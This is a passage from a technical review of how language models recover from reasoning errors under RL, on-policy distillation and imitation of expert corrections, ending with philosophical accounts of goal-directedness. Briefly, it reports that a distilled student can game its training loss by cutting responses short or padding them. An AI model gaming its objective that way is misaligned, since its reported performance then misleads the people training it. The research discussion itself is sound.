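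Xu and colleagues also compared three sources of flawed prefixes for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Prefixes in RL | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 39.6% |
| Random tokens | 40.5% |
| The student's own failures before RL | 40.7% |
| The weaker model's failures | 42.2% |

The student's own failures did more harm at first, lowering its accuracy by 14.9 points on average over the measured training steps, compared with 6.9 for the weaker model's failures. But the student soon learned to deal with them. Late in training, they lowered its accuracy by only 2.2 points, while the weaker model's failures still lowered it by 3.9. Kim's result with refreshed prefixes suggests that newer failures from the student might have remained useful for longer.

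In this experiment, RL on the student's continuations helped even when the mistakes were not the student's own. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy, but they did not test recovery separately or check whether the training hurt performance after correct openings. They do show three solutions in which the student repairs or abandons a flawed approach. The student's responses during training were 1.89 times as long as with ordinary RL, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

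### A model that plants its own errors

GASP, a method from Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, has one model play two roles, polluter and agent. The polluter rewrites about a tenth of a correct trace so that the text stays coherent but misleads, and the agent continues from the altered trace. The agent earns a reward when its answer is right, and the polluter earns one when that answer is wrong, so the errors become harder to recover from as the agent improves.

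At first, the agent almost never recovers, and most groups of attempts give RL nothing to learn from. GASP therefore shows the model the original and altered passages side by side and has it write a short repair. GASP then trains the agent to produce that repair when it sees only the altered passage.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a small maze. A program that had learned the route to the goal from one starting point was then started in a misleading corridor. With a reward only for reaching the goal, it wandered for a long time and partly forgot the route it knew. When it also imitated its own occasional returns to that route, it soon learned to go back and follow it.

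Tests of the full method used four language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on school arithmetic problems that each model had solved in all four attempts. GPT-5 wrote the planted errors. The last column gives the models' success at revising their own wrong answers to other problems. Each range spans the results for the four models.

| Training | Recovery from planted errors | Success at revising own wrong answers |
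|---|---|---|
| None | 12–15% | 0–4% |
| Reward only | 34–44% | 2–6% |
| Reward and repairs by GPT-5 | 53–67% | 3–9% |
| Reward and the model's own repairs | 96–99% | 6–11% |

The reward alone roughly tripled recovery, and adding the model's own repairs more than doubled it again. Repairs by GPT-5, a much stronger model, helped less. Li and colleagues attribute this to the low probability the models gave GPT-5's wording. They argue that imitating a repair improves the expected reward roughly in proportion to the probability the model already gives it. This assumes that the repairs are otherwise comparable, but training on unlikely text often changes the parameters more.

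The last column shows that the models still failed to correct about nine in ten of their own wrong answers, even though they became almost perfect at repairing planted errors. Wu's students also did better on planted errors than on natural ones. The two columns are not directly comparable, because the wrong answers came from problems that the model had just failed. Even so, RL on planted errors seems to leave much of the difficulty with natural errors unsolved.

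### Does RL create the skill or amplify it?

A rival interpretation is that RL only increases how often the model uses its existing ability to recover, without creating a new one. Rajani and colleagues argued more broadly in 2025 that GRPO amplifies existing capabilities, while SFT replaces them. The reward mechanism is consistent with this interpretation because it can reinforce a recovery only after the student has produced one. Wei and Kim's theorem is also consistent with it, since every move that RL strengthens in the theorem already had some probability after pretraining.

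Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, provide related evidence about problem-solving in general. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on school arithmetic traces. In many of these traces, a program had inserted an error and carried it through to the answer. They repeated the fine-tuning with 361 versions of the data, then applied the same RL to each resulting model.

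Before RL, average accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean traces to 13.8% when every trace was corrupted. After RL, it was about 60% in both cases. The traces contained no corrections to copy, so the models must have drawn on other abilities or found the solutions during RL. The models regained accuracy over the course of training, but Misra and colleagues did not test whether they recovered from errors within a trace.

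In a second experiment, Misra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on eight short examples with the right layout but wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After RL, this model reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% after SFT on the full set of clean traces and 35.0% after RL with no SFT. The eight examples cannot have taught the model arithmetic, because their sums were wrong. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of a solution from SFT and how to reason within that form from RL.

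These scores count a problem as solved if either of two attempts is right. With a single attempt, the other starting points led RL without SFT by up to 39 points. With 32 attempts, RL without SFT reached 80.1%, and the others led by less than 10 points. The weaker model could therefore produce many of the right solutions but did so rarely, as amplification predicts. All the models compared had been through RL, so the comparison does not show what the original model could do. The results also come from one small model and one set of problems.

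The studies of flawed prefixes can't show whether RL enables a model to recover from errors it previously couldn't, because they chose conditions in which amplifying its existing ability would be enough. Kim and colleagues used problems that the model almost always solved and looked for prefixes from which it succeeded about half the time. GASP used only problems that the model solved reliably, and had the model write the repairs itself. A direct test would collect prefixes from which the original model fails in all of, say, 1,000 continuations, and measure whether it recovers from them after RL.

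DenoiseRL shows how RL might give a model a new ability by amplifying existing ones in stages. Its prefixes get longer only as the student learns to recover from shorter ones, so the student may eventually recover from prefixes it could not have handled at the start.

Amplifying a skill the model already has can also make a large practical difference. A model that recovers from one planted error in eight is of little use on long tasks, whereas one that nearly always recovers may be reliable. But methods other than reinforcement learning can also bring out an existing skill. In Tsui's test, adding the word "Wait" was often enough, and OpenThinker3-1.5B recovered well after training only to copy another model's reasoning.

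## Training on the student's own outputs with a teacher instead of a reward

In on-policy distillation, the student trains on its own text, as in RL, but a teacher's probability for each token replaces the reward. Nothing in the training checks the final answer. The method can therefore help show whether students improve because they practise on their own text or because they optimise for correct answers. It can't fully separate the two causes, because the teacher has often been trained with rewards itself.

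### What the student learns at one token

Thinking Machines builds on-policy distillation out of an ordinary RL program. Each round has four steps:

1. The student writes several attempts at each question, and the program records the probability the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads each attempt in a single pass, without writing anything, and assigns its own probabilities to the same tokens.
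3. The program works out each token's penalty, the difference between the two log probabilities.
4. An RL update makes tokens with a positive penalty less likely and tokens with a negative penalty more likely. The next round uses new attempts from the updated student.

The loss is the average total penalty over the student's own attempts:

L(θ) = E [ Σₜ ( log π_student(yₜ | cₜ) − log π_teacher(yₜ | cₜ) ) ]

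where E stands for the average over questions and attempts. Because the penalty doesn't depend on the answer, training can also use unfinished attempts.

Suppose the student has just written "7 × 12 = 74." and the two models give the next token these (invented) probabilities:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74, to begin the subtraction | 0.90 | 0.30 | +1.10 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 0.60 | −2.48 |
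| Another token | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.69 |

The penalties average 0.83 when weighted by the student's probabilities, which is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence at this prefix. The student carries on with 74 in 18 of 20 attempts that reach this point, and training makes that less likely. It writes "Wait" in one of 20, and the negative penalty acts as a reward for starting a correction. RL on final answers would reward "Wait" only if the attempt went on to succeed.

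The strength of this lesson depends on the student. A small training step raises a token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, in proportion to

π_student × (average penalty − the token's penalty)

For "Wait" this is 0.05 × (0.83 + 2.48), or about 0.17. If the student gave "Wait" a probability of only 0.001, with the difference added to the probability of 74, the result would be about 0.007, even though the teacher's probabilities are unchanged. Training on "Wait" as a label, as DAgger would, would then give 0.999. With this loss, on-policy distillation therefore resembles RL in that it mostly strengthens corrections the student already sometimes writes. Thinking Machines says more generally that SFT can introduce tokens the student would not have written, while reverse KL selects among those it might.

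Some versions compare the two models on many candidate tokens at each position instead of only the one the student wrote. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that this made little difference to accuracy. Only a version restricted to the student's single most probable token did clearly worse.

### Where it follows DAgger and where it departs

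Thinking Machines credits DAgger as an inspiration for on-policy distillation. In both methods, the student reaches a situation by its own actions, and the expert then shows what to do there. The expert's guidance at that point covers only the next step, not the earlier choices that led there. For example, if the student has written "7 × 12 = 74.", the teacher's feedback at that point applies to the token that comes next.

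On-policy distillation usually updates each token using only that token's own penalty, which is a simplification. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) write out the exact gradient of the loss over a whole attempt, in which the attempt's total penalty multiplies the update for every token. With that gradient, the token 74 would also be penalized for any trouble it caused later. Thinking Machines tried including future penalties and saw no improvement.

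The two methods differ in these ways:

| | DAgger | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert supplies | One action per situation | Probabilities for one or more tokens |
| Who acts during practice | The student, optionally mixed with the expert | The student, sampling from its own probabilities |
| What happens to old data | It stays in a growing collection | New attempts replace it |

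A teacher's distribution contains more information than a single label because it shows that continuing from 74 is possible but correcting it is better. Using fresh attempts also keeps the training focused on the student's current mistakes. However, DAgger's guarantee depends on training on the growing collection of attempts, not only the latest ones.

### From GKD and MiniLLM to Qwen3

Two papers from 2023 brought the idea to language models. One of them, *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, introduced Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), which lets the trainer choose how much of the training text the student writes and how to measure the student's divergence from the teacher. In one experiment, the teacher and the student were the same size of FLAN-T5, an older language model. The teacher, which had been trained on school arithmetic, scored 20.5%, and the student, which had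 not, scored 14.4%. After distillation, students outscored the teacher, and the best results came from training entirely on student-written text. A student of the same size can in principle copy its teacher exactly, so limited capacity probably doesn't explain the advantage of student-written text over ordinary distillation.

*MiniLLM* (2023) focused on the direction of the KL divergence. Ordinary distillation uses forward KL, which penalises a student for giving too little probability to anything the teacher might write. A small student then spreads its probability over more kinds of text than it can handle, including text the teacher would almost never write. Reverse KL penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not, so the student can concentrate on one good way of solving a problem. *MiniLLM* reports lower exposure bias and better long texts, but *LLMR* (2024), which proposed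 a competing method, measured high exposure bias after distillation with either direction. Both papers' claims concern the student's error on its own text, not whether it repairs a mistake.

The Qwen3 technical report of 2025 compared the method with RL, starting from a student that had already copied a teacher. Thinking Machines reproduces its results:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
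|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computing time. In October 2025, Thinking Machines tried to reproduce this result with Qwen3-8B-Base. Supervised fine-tuning on 400,000 problems with traces from QwQ-32B brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%.

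Thinking Machines extrapolated that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million problems to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation needed about one-ninth as much computation as SFT if the teacher's traces already existed, and about one-thirtieth as much if the teacher had to generate them first. These savings are less certain than the scores because nobody ran the longer SFT. The RL entry in the comparison also appears to be Qwen3's result rather than a new run.

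These results show that a student can improve a lot by training on its own outputs, without any reward for right answers. They are weaker evidence that the improvement came from using the student's outputs instead of a teacher's, because Thinking Machines changed the teacher along with the method. It used QwQ-32B's traces for SFT and then Qwen3-8B as the teacher for on-policy distillation.

### Practice can also undo what RL taught

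Li and colleagues tested when the method works and found that it depends heavily on the teacher. Their student was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after further RL. The other, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was a larger model that, like the student, had learned from R1's traces. It scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. The student closed more than 80% of the gap in accuracy when JustRL-1.5B was the teacher, but did not improve with the larger teacher.

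Li and colleagues then reversed the roles, using JustRL-1.5B as the student and the model it was trained from, before RL, as the teacher. The student's accuracy fell almost exactly to its pre-RL level. It fell to about the same level with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, even though that model scored higher than JustRL-1.5B.

In these runs, the student trained only on its own outputs and still lost what it had learned from RL. Li and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation transfers the teacher's reasoning patterns, regardless of the teacher's scores, and that a teacher is useful only if it has learned something the student hasn't. In their successful runs, the teacher had learned this through RL. A reward may therefore still matter, with the student learning from it indirectly through the teacher.

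Li and colleagues measured only accuracy in the reversal, but it would also make a good test of recovery. In Li and Goyal's experiments, two models trained with RL from the same R1 student recovered from distractions far more often than the student did. Distilling one of them back towards the student could show whether recovery disappears along with accuracy.

When student and teacher reason in very different styles, Li and colleagues got better final results by fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's responses before starting on-policy distillation. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* describes the method as guiding a student's exploration without raising the limit of what it can do. It also warns that the student can take a shortcut, lowering its total penalty by cutting its responses short or padding them.

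### When the teacher reads text it would never write

On-policy distillation removes the student's exposure bias but gives the teacher unfamiliar prefixes, a problem Wang and colleagues call reversed exposure bias. A teacher that almost never writes "7 × 12 = 74" may predict poorly what should follow it, and several pages of a weak student's algebra are even less like what it would write.

Part of their evidence is that the teacher gives the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student does, so its feedback mostly discourages those tokens. But any teacher that differs from the student, even a perfect one, would give them lower log probabilities on average. The student's log probability minus the teacher's, averaged over text the student wrote, is the reverse KL divergence, which is positive whenever the two models differ.

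Having the teacher continue the student's text is a better test. Li and colleagues took student attempts longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them at several points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 points above the student's after 1,000 tokens of student text, but 2 points above after 16,000. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. The teacher's accuracy fell rapidly towards the student's low level as the student's text got longer.

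These in effect test whether the teacher can recover from the student's errors, and it fails when the student has gone far enough wrong. Von Recum and colleagues got a much better result when QwQ-32B took over from a weak model, but each of their traces was correct up to a single inserted change. Li and colleagues' sample probably overstates the problem for ordinary attempts, because a student that has written more than 16,000 tokens is often lost. Even so, a teacher that can't recover from a prefix is unlikely to teach the student how to.

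Wang and colleagues' remedy is to let the teacher correct from an earlier point. The method, called MOTAB, produces training text in four steps:

1. The student reasons step by step, and the teacher scores each step by the typical probability it gives to the step's tokens (their geometric mean).
2. Generation stops when a score falls below a threshold. The threshold is lower where the teacher itself is unsure, because several continuations may be reasonable there.
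3. A program looks back for the step at which the score dropped most sharply, and the teacher writes a new continuation from just before it.
4. The program joins the student's text, including the bad steps, to the teacher's continuation with a word such as "However".

In the egg problem, the score might not trigger the alarm until the student writes "74 − 29 = 45". The program would then go back to the wrong product, and the teacher would solve the problem from there. The training text would read "7 × 12 = 74. 74 − 29 = 45. However, 7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 29 = 55." This text teaches the student to continue from 74, which the teacher never has to do.

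Going back to an earlier point before the teacher takes over seems to matter. When the teacher took over at the alarm instead, accuracy fell from 34.2% to 30.8% on AIME 2024 and from 31.7% to 27.9% on AIME 2025. These drops of eight and nine answers out of 240 are somewhat larger than those from leaving out the student's faulty steps. They are the study's most direct sign that a flawed prefix makes the teacher's help less effective.

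A comparison with on-policy distillation suggests that the damage is limited. The student here was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher Qwen3-8B:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | 500 mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.8% | 21.3% | 69.0% |
| On-policy distillation, comparing several tokens | 32.9% | 30.4% | 79.2% |
| MOTAB | 33.8% | 31.7% | 79.0% |

MOTAB and on-policy distillation perform about equally well, and both do much better than SFT. If reversed exposure bias were a serious handicap for students of this kind, MOTAB should have clearly outperformed on-policy distillation, since it was designed to avoid that bias. MOTAB's main advantage may be practical, because it uses less memory and works with teachers that tokenize text differently from the student.

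### Early tokens teach more than late ones

Xie and colleagues also tested which part of a response the student learns from. They trained Qwen3-0.6B with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and applied the loss to only part of each response. Using the first 30% of the tokens worked at least as well as using all of them, but the student learned very little from the last 30%.

Xie and colleagues attribute the poor result to the teacher becoming less reliable later in a response. Another reason is that early tokens determine how the student approaches a problem. A student trained only on the ends of its responses keeps making the same early mistakes, so it can learn only what to do after them. The result therefore suggests that on-policy distillation raises accuracy mainly by preventing mistakes or correcting them early, and does little to help the student recover late in a response. Xie and colleagues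 did not test this interpretation, and the early tokens may also contain many corrections.

Long responses can also make training unstable. Li and colleagues tried six limits on response length and got the best results at 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, the student's and teacher's most probable tokens suddenly stopped matching late in training. With the longest limit, the student first became very uncertain at the ends of its responses, and the uncertainty spread towards the beginning as training went on.

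Xie and colleagues' remedy gives each token the weight

1 + 0.5 × (1 − d)

where d is the share of the response's total disagreement between student and teacher that has built up before that token. The weight falls from 1.5 at the start to about 1 at the end. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, this raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 42.4% to 49.3% after ten training steps, but only from 48.0% to 49.7% by the end. Late tokens seem to slow learning more than they limit it, at least in this setting.

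### A teacher that has seen the solution

On-policy distillation normally needs a second, better model. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) proposed using one model as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question. The teacher is the same model with a correct solution added to its prompt, and it assigns probabilities to the tokens of the student's attempt. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy comparable to GRPO's while generating 8 to 12 times fewer tokens, partly because they cut off each attempt at 1,024 tokens, compared with 16,384 for GRPO.

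The method can make models that write long traces less accurate. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, applied it to five such models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions fell in all five, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. The largest drop, in Qwen3-1.7B, was 17% of that model's original score.

Further runs with Qwen3-1.7B separate the effect of the visible solution from that of on-policy training:

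| Training | Average accuracy | Uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 3.85 |
| Larger teacher that sees only the question | 39.2% | 3.79 |
| Larger teacher that also sees a solution | 35.0% | 2.54 |
| Self-distillation with a visible solution | 30.8% | – |

All the training runs cut attempts off at 4,096 tokens, so short attempts alone can't explain the losses. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it a full solution. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per response, the self-distilled models did as well as before or better, but at limits of 32,000 and above they did worse than before.

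Kaur and colleagues suggest that a teacher that is given the solution discourages words a model uses to reconsider, such as "wait". Reconsidering is of little use when the solution is available, but the student has to work without it. In one attempt that ended in a wrong answer, the teacher with the solution gave "wait" about 1/140 of the probability the student gave it. The teacher without the solution did not discourage reconsideration in this way.

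The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive, and Kaur and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it caused the drop. They examine only a few attempts token by token, and they count words such as "wait" rather than successful corrections. *First Try Matters* found that most reflection only confirms an answer, so a model could use "wait" much less often without recovering from fewer errors. But accuracy also fell, and only when the teacher had information that the student would lack. Training a model on its own outputs can apparently weaken its habit of checking if the feedback comes from a teacher that does not need to check.

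### An expert that finishes an agent's run

A language-model agent works in many turns, each with some reasoning and an action such as opening a file or running a test, so a mistake changes both the prefix and the environment. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) adapted DAgger to agents that repair software.

The student starts a task, and at a randomly chosen turn, up to the 30th, an expert model takes over and works to the end. A program keeps runs whose final code passes its tests and discards those with obvious loops. The student then trains by SFT on only the expert's turns, with its own turns as the prefix. In one run, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it.

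In DAgger, the expert supplies one action at a time, which makes it hard to judge whether that action was good. If the expert instead takes over and finishes the attempt, tests can check the result. But most of the text after the expert takes over then follows from the expert's actions rather than the student's, and the method has no guarantee like DAgger's.

The main experiment used a 32-billion-parameter student already trained to imitate 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also served as the expert. The table gives the share of 500 real software problems that the student solved.

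| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 complete expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 complete expert runs | 40.0% |

The student in the third row solved 23 more problems than the one trained on 2,000 complete expert runs. Lauffer and colleagues report a relative improvement over ordinary imitation of 13%, and of 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student. A mixture of the two kinds of run worked better than either kind alone.

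The student's own turns were useful as a prefix, but when the loss included them, the larger student solved only 31.8% of the problems. The smaller student did no worse. Fine-tuning the larger student on its own complete runs, even successful ones, also lowered its score severely. Practice on its own output without an expert therefore didn't help, at least when training imitated the successes and made no use of the failures. In mathematics, by contrast, Yan and colleagues had found that excluding the student's part from the loss slightly lowered the scores. Agents' runs may differ because they contain more repetition, such as reading the same file over and over, and selecting successful runs doesn't remove it.

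The timing of the switch mattered little. Students trained on early, middle and late takeovers solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of problems, respectively, a difference of at most eight problems. The results showed no sign that late corrections were worthless, whereas Xie and colleagues found the last tokens of a response nearly worthless. Recovering from a bad start may be easier in a software environment than in a long piece of algebra, because the expert can reread the files and run the tests.

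### Accuracy in place of recovery

None of these studies measured whether students recovered from errors more often after training. They compared final scores and mostly inferred recovery from them. Scores could also rise because students made fewer mistakes, and the position experiments suggest that fewer mistakes explain much of the gain.

Lauffer and colleagues came closer by having GPT-5 classify their agents' failures. Among runs in which the agent never submitted a solution, it was stuck in a loop in 50% after training on complete expert runs and in 52% to 54% after training that included corrections. There is no sign here that the corrections taught agents to break out of loops, although the category is broad and the runs that still end without a submission may be the hardest ones.

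The most encouraging result is Qwen3-1.7B's top score in Li and Goyal's distraction test. Qwen3's developers used on-policy distillation, but they also trained the small models on text generated by larger models. The test did not include a version from between the two stages, so it can't separate their effects. The three students in Qwen3's own comparison would be ideal for that. All three share a starting point, where one stopped, while another went on to RL and the third to on-policy distillation. An experimenter could compare how often each one recovers from its own errors.

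## Persistence and recovery as criteria of having a goal

Philosophers have used recovery as a sign that a system has a goal. A hunting cat goes round a fallen branch that blocks its path, whereas a rolling stone stops. Since the 1940s, engineers, biologists and philosophers have tried to define goal-directedness by this difference, without mentioning thoughts or wishes, so that the definition can apply to both animals and machines. These definitions often use the terms persistence, which means continuing towards an end or returning to it after a disturbance, and plasticity, which means reaching the same end by different routes or from different starting points. If the definitions are right, a model that gets back to the right answer after a mistake shows some goal-directedness, meaning that its behaviour is organised around bringing about an end.

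### Behaviour controlled by its own error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they define as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition. A clock does not, because its movement has no such final condition, even though its designer had a purpose. A gun does not meet it either, because someone can fire it at random.

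They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague and make the idea more precise with negative feedback, in which the object's remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next. If the target lies to the left, the torpedo steers left. They reserve the word "teleological" for this kind of behaviour. Only the present error acts on the torpedo, so the account needs no future cause.

Feedback doesn't guarantee success. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, then overcorrect by more each time until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with a damaged cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass to their mouths. A reasoning model that kept changing 84 to 74 and back until it ran out of tokens would fail in a similar way, correcting itself repeatedly without recovering.

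The paper also allows for purposeful behaviour that cannot be corrected once it has begun. A snake needs information about a frog before striking at it, but the strike is so fast that no signal from the frog can alter it.

### Different routes to the same end

The British philosopher Richard Braithwaite treated plasticity as central to goal-directed behaviour. He called behaviour plastic if it would reach its goal in more than one set of circumstances. More recently, Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* builds a definition of goal-directedness on Braithwaite's 1947 version of the idea.

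The criterion in Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) is directive correlation, a match between what a system does and what its situation requires. An earlier event affects both the system's response and the circumstances the response has to fit, and the two must match over a range of such events. In the egg problem, a model that wrongly wrote 74 as the product has to add 10, and one that wrote 94 has to subtract 10. A model that always added 10 would repair the first mistake by luck and make the second worse, so it would not meet the criterion.

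The philosopher Ernest Nagel combined the two marks. As Bedau summarises his view in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, behaviour is plastic if it can reach the goal by alternative paths or from different starting positions, and persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust to whatever might stop it from reaching the goal. Bedau's example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and its muscles change how fast they release water into it.

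The biologist Daniel McShea also uses persistence and plasticity as criteria but looks for their cause outside the system. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, argues that food-seeking animals, thermostats, torpedoes and evolution share one organisation, in which an entity moves within a larger structure that directs it. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, adds that persistence and plasticity arise when this direction is weak enough to let the entity stray but strong enough to bring it back.

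### A small target and a wide basin

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives a more recent definition, which applies to the whole situation rather than to a separate system within it. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so after disturbances. Builders with a plan, materials and food form such a system, because if someone removes a wall at night, they replace it in the morning. A satellite in orbit is not an optimising system, because a push leaves it in a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

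One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

which lowers the value of (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next value is 2.916, and later ones continue down to 1.414. The basin is narrower than Flint's description of it, though. Overwriting the guess with −1 sends the program to −1.414, which is just as good a minimum, and overwriting it with 30 makes the values grow without limit. So the program can recover its steady course after a disturbance and still settle on the wrong answer.

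Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree and describes three features of optimising systems. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system survives, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly one can separate the part that does the work from the part it works on. Retargetability is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target. A robot that moves a vase scores high on duality, because the robot is separate from the vase, and on retargetability, because changing a few bits in its memory sends the vase elsewhere. A tree is hard to divide into two such parts, but it is robust, since it can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down.

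### Acting differently when actions have different effects

These definitions all depend on whether the system recovers after a disturbance. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

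Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, the two figures swap. A mouse that learns of the change, for instance over repeated trials, will start going left.

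On this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch on the cooler in a cold room and make the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it are an agent together. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for RL. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer adapts.

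This distinction is not the same as the one between on-policy and off-policy training. Suppose the answer check in the egg problem began to reward 45 instead of 55. RL would change what the student writes. SFT on existing traces would not, and neither would on-policy distillation from a fixed teacher, because in both the feedback doesn't depend on what the student's answers lead to. On this account, if a student trained by copying pursues right answers, it does so because the process that shaped its teacher or selected its traces responded to right answers.

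A language model can also adapt without any change to its parameters. If its prompt explains that the "save" command now deletes files, it may well use another command. This can be described as a new policy or as the old policy applied to a new input, depending on how one models the situation.

### Hard cases

The table applies four of the definitions to six cases.

| Case | Negative feedback | Persistence and plasticity | Small target, wide basin | Adapts when its actions have other effects |
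|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No | Yes | Yes, weakly | No |
| Thermostat with its heater | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with its designers |
| Salmon swimming upstream | Yes | Yes | Yes | For some changes |
| Program that sends the same request until it succeeds | Barely | No | Only if the fault ends by itself | No |
| Table with a correction for every foreseen error | Yes, for listed errors | Yes, for listed errors | Yes, for listed errors | Only with its author |
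| Model that writes "wait" and repeats its mistake | No | No | No | No sign of it |

Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the ball because they require an object to supply the energy for its own behaviour, and the ball's energy comes from whoever pushed it up the side. That requirement alone would not be enough, because a candle flame burns its own fuel and straightens after a puff of air, yet few people would say it has a goal.

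It can be hard to tell what goal an animal has. A salmon swimming upstream might be heading for its home stream, or it might simply turn into any current it meets. On an ordinary journey the two look alike. An experimenter could separate them by releasing the fish in a side branch where swimming upstream leads away from home. If the salmon turns back and tries elsewhere, it is using the current only as a means of getting home. A dam would test whether the salmon responds to failure. If it keeps leaping at a wall it can't pass, it is responding to signs of its goal but not to the fact that leaping has stopped working.

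The table of corrections is the hardest case for judging by behaviour, because it recovers perfectly from every error it lists. Suppose a trace has ten steps and each step has 90 possible wrong numbers. A table for single errors then needs 900 entries. If the right repair depends on which two errors occur together, covering pairs takes another 45 × 90², or 364,500, entries. Recovery from many combinations of errors is therefore some evidence against a table, unless each error can be repaired separately, in which case 900 entries are still enough. A student trained on planted errors could resemble such a table. If it did, we would expect it to do poorly on natural errors, as Wu and colleagues' students did.

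### Repeating an act and pursuing an end

Persistence in Nagel's sense means keeping the end constant while letting the action vary. A program that retries a request forever does not persist in this sense, because it repeats the same action. If the server moves to a new address, the program keeps sending requests to the old one.

Infants make a similar mistake. After finding a toy several times in one place, many reach there again even though they have just seen someone hide it in another. Psychologists call this the A-not-B error, and Barandiaran and Rama use it as a case study in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. The infant seems to want the toy but still repeats the old movement.

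Repeating a failed action can be sensible when failure is partly due to chance, as when a telephone line is busy or a model samples its tokens at random. To distinguish this from repetition without a goal, an experimenter has to block the usual route permanently and leave another one open. A system that pursues the goal will eventually try the open route.

The model that writes "wait" and then repeats 74 has a different fault. If it writes "wait" more often after wrong steps than after right ones, something in it responds to the error, but that response doesn't affect the next calculation. The feedback loop is open, as in a thermostat with a working thermometer and a cut wire to the heater. Measuring persistence by counting "wait" would therefore credit the model with persistence it doesn't have.

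### A correct text and a correct answer

A model that replaces a mistaken 74 with 84 may be pursuing the right answer, or it may only be returning to the kind of text it was trained on. After most mistakes, it would write the same words in either case. The models tested by He et al. returned to grammatical prose after a prefix of shuffled words, recovering only the form of the text.

The aims come apart in three kinds of situation:

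- A mistake makes no difference to the answer, such as a wrong date in a step that nothing later depends on. A model that restores correct text will fix it, while a model that pursues the answer can leave it alone.
- The text is faultless but leads elsewhere. In Li and Goyal's test, a correct passage about another question contains no error to repair, and the model has to return to its own question anyway.
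- The usual solution stops working. If a web form rejects "55", a model that pursues the end will try "fifty-five" or look for instructions, even if no trace in its training ever did so.

The last situation is the most informative, because copying the form of a good solution does not help a model handle it. It also requires an environment that responds to the model's actions, which a mathematics problem alone does not provide.

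### Do the criteria admit too much?

The oldest objection to these criteria is that a ball in a bowl meets them. It returns to the bottom from every side, so it is both persistent and plastic. The same is true of a pendulum and of nearly everything else that settles into equilibrium. Nagel accepted that a definition covering all of these would be superfluous.

He therefore added that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent of one another, so that a given value of one is compatible with any value of the others. Bedau tests several readings of this condition by building pendulums:

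- If the system needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, since temperature changes the band's length and gravity does the rest.
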